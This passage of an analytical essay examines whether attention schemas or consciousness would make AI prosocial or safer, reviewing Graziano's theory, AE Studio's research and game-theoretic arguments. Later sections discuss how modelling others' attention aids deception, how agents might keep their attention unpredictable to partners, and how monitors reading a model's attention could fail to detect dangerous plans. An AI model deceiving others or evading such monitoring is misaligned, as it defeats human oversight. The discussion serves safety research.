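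The essay starts from human evolution. In passages quoted by the news site Futurism, Graziano argues that consciousness helps make people empathetic and prosocial, and that without it they would be sociopaths because they would lack "the tools for prosocial behavior". According to his theory, a machine with no attention schema would lack the sense people have that others have minds. This might not matter much while chatbots were "essentially toys", as he put it at the time, but a sociopathic machine that could make consequential decisions would be very dangerous. He therefore thinks AI will need consciousness to share human values.

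He also proposed a way to check for it, a reverse Turing test in which a machine, rather than a person, has to tell whether it is talking to a human or a machine. This would measure how well the machine understands minds, but passing wouldn't show that it is prosocial, since a con artist would also pass easily.

Graziano returned to the argument in *Michael Graziano*, a 2026 interview by PRISM, an organisation that works on the prospect of conscious machines. According to PRISM's summary, he thinks people are building sociopathic machines. He argues that giving them self-models and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, could make them cooperative and not merely compliant. He also thinks conscious AI would probably be safer than "zombie AI", which would be intelligent but not conscious.

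PRISM doesn't mention the experiments by Farrell and colleagues in its summary or its reading list. For listeners interested in AI, it recommends the 2017 paper, which came out four years before the lab first tested an attention schema in a network. The public case for prosocial AI rests mainly on a theory about people, and the question is how much the experiments add to it.

### AE Studio's part

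AE Studio funded and co-wrote the self-modelling study, and its work with Graziano also partly led to the *Wall Street Journal* essay, according to *What's Consciousness?*, an essay for the company's website (Hodgeson and Rosenblatt, 2023). Hodgeson and Rosenblatt link attention schemas to kindness more directly than Farrell and colleagues do. They write that people are more inclined to collaborate with someone, and less inclined to exploit them, if they believe that person has a conscious experience like their own.

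In one of their examples, a person and a pet dog model each other's attention and form a bond, so the thought of turning the dog into food is abhorrent. But a deer hunter also has to model the deer's attention well to avoid being noticed. The bond seems to be what protects the dog, and people can model an animal's attention without forming one.

Later in 2023, AE Studio published an agenda for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values and intentions. The first of its ten ideas was "reverse-engineering prosociality", or working out how the brain produces prosocial behaviour and building something similar into AI. The agenda listed the attention schema as one of several ingredients, along with empathy, theory of mind, self-control and altruism. This seems sensible, because an attention schema might contribute to prosocial behaviour without being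 enough to produce it. If so, a result about attention schemas tells us little about the other ingredients.

AE Studio's *AE and AI Alignment* lists Graziano's research among the work the company has funded, and Farrell and colleagues acknowledge grants from AE Studio and the US National Institute of Mental Health. Judd Rosenblatt and Mike Vaiana of AE Studio, who co-authored the self-modelling study, discussed it on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The description of the episode, *Biologically Inspired AI Alignment*, counts the study as one of two notable results in "cooperative and less deceptive AI systems", although none of the networks in it cooperated with anything.

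The other result came from self-other overlap, a method that AE Studio developed separately. It trains a model to use similar internal representations when reasoning about itself and about others. The hope is that a model will be less inclined to deceive others if it represents them much as it represents itself. This method targets motives more directly than an attention schema does. The AI Alignment Foundation, a nonprofit that AE Studio founded, lists self-other overlap in its active portfolio but not attention schemas.

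### Two versions of the paper

Farrell and colleagues made their paper more cautious about AI when they revised it. In the discussion section of the November 2024 version, titled *Improving How Agents Cooperate*, they suggested that the same principles might improve the prosocial behaviour of machines. The August 2025 version, titled *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, no longer mentions prosocial behaviour. In it, they conclude that an attention schema has properties that help with "mutual interpretability and interactive behavior", and speculate that the same might be true of people.

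The 2025 version retains the three experiments and an interest in practical uses. Its introduction still includes the hope that attention schemas will help in "shaping agents that have better social cooperative abilities".

The newer conclusion fits the results better, since the largest effect in the judging task was on how easy a network was to read. Farrell and colleagues also speculate about people. Research on social cognition has mostly asked how one person understands another, and they suggest that how people make themselves easy to understand may matter at least as much. The networks can't provide much evidence for this, because people and transformers attend so differently. The important change for the argument about AI is that the later version keeps the claim about prediction but drops the earlier suggestion about conduct.

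### Coordination without concern

Some simple algebra shows why the colouring game cannot reveal whether one network cares about another. Suppose that an agent tries to maximise

U = r_self + λ·r_partner

where r_self is its own reward, r_partner is its partner's reward, and λ is how much it cares about its partner. A purely selfish agent has a λ of zero, and a spiteful one has a negative λ. With the colouring game's shared reward R, the formula becomes

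U = (1 + λ)·R

For any λ above −1, whatever raises R also raises U. The best choice of pixels is therefore the same whether an agent cares deeply about its partner, doesn't care at all, or is even mildly spiteful.

Concern for a partner affects an agent's behaviour only when their rewards differ. Suppose an agent can take 3 points and leave its partner with nothing, or take 2 and give its partner 2. If λ is the weight it puts on its partner's reward, it will choose the second option only if 2 + 2λ is more than 3, so λ must be above 0.5. An attention schema could help the agent predict what its partner will do, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it would raise λ.

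Attention largely determines which things an agent responds to, but not how it responds. Two people who notice the same dropped wallet will both think about it, but one may return it while the other keeps it.

The comparison with sociopaths has the same problem. In an article about the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's work, USC Dornsife, part of the University of Southern California, describes sociopaths as people who feel little or no concern for the pain of others. Someone who lacks that concern may still understand other people perfectly well. This is awkward for Graziano, whose attention schema theory holds that people say they are conscious because they have an attention schema. Human sociopaths also say they are conscious, so they presumably have an attention schema too, but it hasn't made them kind.

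Graziano's best reply is that he called consciousness part of a tool kit, and a tool can be necessary without being sufficient. A well-meaning cook won't think to warn a colleague about a hot pan if he can't tell that the colleague hasn't noticed it. If future machines have good motives, a model of people's attention could make those motives much more useful. I find this a convincing case for adding attention schemas to machines that already care about people, but it doesn't explain where the caring would come from.

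Emotion is one possible source, and Graziano thinks current chatbots almost certainly don't have it. According to PRISM, his reason is that they lack an autonomic nervous system, the part of the nervous system that controls functions such as heart rate. An attention schema wouldn't supply one. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reviewed Graziano's 2019 book *Rethinking Consciousness* in *Book review* (2020). He calls the proposal to build conscious AI for the sake of safety "not an unreasonable idea", but presumes that the machines would also need other human-like emotions, perhaps with jealousy turned off.

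### The same skill helps with deception

Byrnes also points out that a model of other people's attention is useful for deceiving them. Pickpockets, for example, need to know where their victims' attention is so they can steal from somewhere else. If an attention schema makes a machine better at reading people, a machine with bad aims would benefit as well.

AE Studio has raised a related worry, that making models more socially intelligent could advance dangerous capabilities. It said this in a discussion of its 2023 agenda, in reply to a reader who proposed a language model designed to keep track of the people it talks to. AE Studio added that it was generally more interested in methods that target alignment without advancing social capabilities.

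By that standard, the receiver's improvement in the judging task is a social capability that calls for caution. The sender's improvement was more than three times as large. It makes a network's own attention easier to read, which should, if anything, make it harder for the network to deceive others. Leaving schemas out would not prevent machines from learning to model their partners, since the soup-making agents learned to do so without them.

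### Are readable agents easier to trust?

The best argument for taking the results seriously as evidence about safety is that an agent is easier to trust, whatever its motives, if it can't hide its next move. A partner that can see the agent is about to cheat can refuse to cooperate, so cheating stops being worthwhile.

How readable would the agent have to be? Suppose that two agents each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. One of them can read the other's intention correctly with probability p, and it cooperates only when it expects cooperation. The agent being read can then expect:

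- 3p points if it cooperates, because its partner cooperates only after reading it correctly;
- p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p, points if it cheats, because it gets 5 when its partner misreads it and 1 otherwise.

An agent scores more on average by cooperating once others can predict its choice with an accuracy (p) above 5/7, or about 71%. If they guess at random, cooperating earns an average of 1.5 points and cheating earns 3. At 90% accuracy, cooperating earns 2.7 and cheating earns 1.4. Even a completely selfish agent would therefore have good reason to cooperate if others could read it accurately enough.

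The 71% and the accuracy of up to 81% in the judging task measure different things. The receivers never had to tell whether a network was about to cooperate or cheat, and a network's attention could be very orderly in either case.

The larger difficulty is that agents might stop being readable when they can gain by hiding something or surprising others. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that being easy to understand is probably a disadvantage in competition. Their experiments didn't reward concealment. The senders were classifying pictures, and in the colouring game concealment would only have lowered the shared reward.

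Self-prediction wouldn't necessarily prevent this. A network has to keep its attention regular in order to predict it, but other agents may not be able to detect that regularity. Someone who has memorised a list of random numbers knows which one comes next, while a listener doesn't. Similarly, a schema network predicts its attention from an internal state that its partner can't see, so in principle it could learn patterns that are hard to predict without access to that state. Whether training would produce such patterns is an open question, but the experiments give no reason to rule it out.

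### Other networks and human overseers

Farrell and colleagues describe a schema network as more "interpretable" to other networks, but AI safety researchers usually use that word to mean that a person can understand what a network is doing and why. When a receiver correctly labels a recording as real, a person gets no explanation to check.

People could train a second network to monitor a model's attention and raise an alarm, rather than reading the attention themselves, and more regular attention might be easier to monitor. A model's developers can record its attention directly, as the researchers did here, so they would have an advantage over a rival who sees only its behaviour. Such monitoring is probably the most practical use for the sender effect. But the researchers trained each receiver on 1,314 labelled recordings, half of them scrambled, and scrambled recordings are easy to make.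 A developer who wanted to detect dangerous plans would need examples of such plans, or a very good substitute.

The size of the networks is another reason for caution. They were trained on 1,912 pictures to make choices such as whether a picture showed a golf ball or a garbage truck, and the researchers recorded three attention heads from a single block. A large language model has many such blocks and can do things an image classifier can't, such as lie. Small networks are still a reasonable place to start, because researchers can train many copies and compare them. Farrell and colleagues chose transformer attention partly because chatbots use it too. The shared mechanism makes it feasible to try an attention schema in a chatbot, and Saxena and colleagues have already put a different kind into a small language model, but we can't infer from the shared mechanism that the social effects would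 carry over.

### Consciousness is a separate question

None of these experiments tests whether a network is conscious. Graziano's theory aims to explain why people claim to be conscious, and the schema networks can't make that claim because they output only labels, painted pixels and predictions of attention scores.

In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) argue that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. They conclude that AI running on silicon is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Fleming (2026) objects that they define intelligence so broadly that it includes any ability researchers could measure in a machine, so no such ability could count as evidence of consciousness.

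Graziano's safety case doesn't depend entirely on who is right. His 2017 paper describes a machine that attributes consciousness to itself and to people, and uses this to predict what people will do. Such a machine could have the social abilities he hopes for even if it felt nothing. But it would also seem conscious, and Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that even building machines that only seem conscious is a bad idea. One concern Seth and colleagues raise is that people who believe AI is conscious may divert attention from the welfare of humans and other animals.
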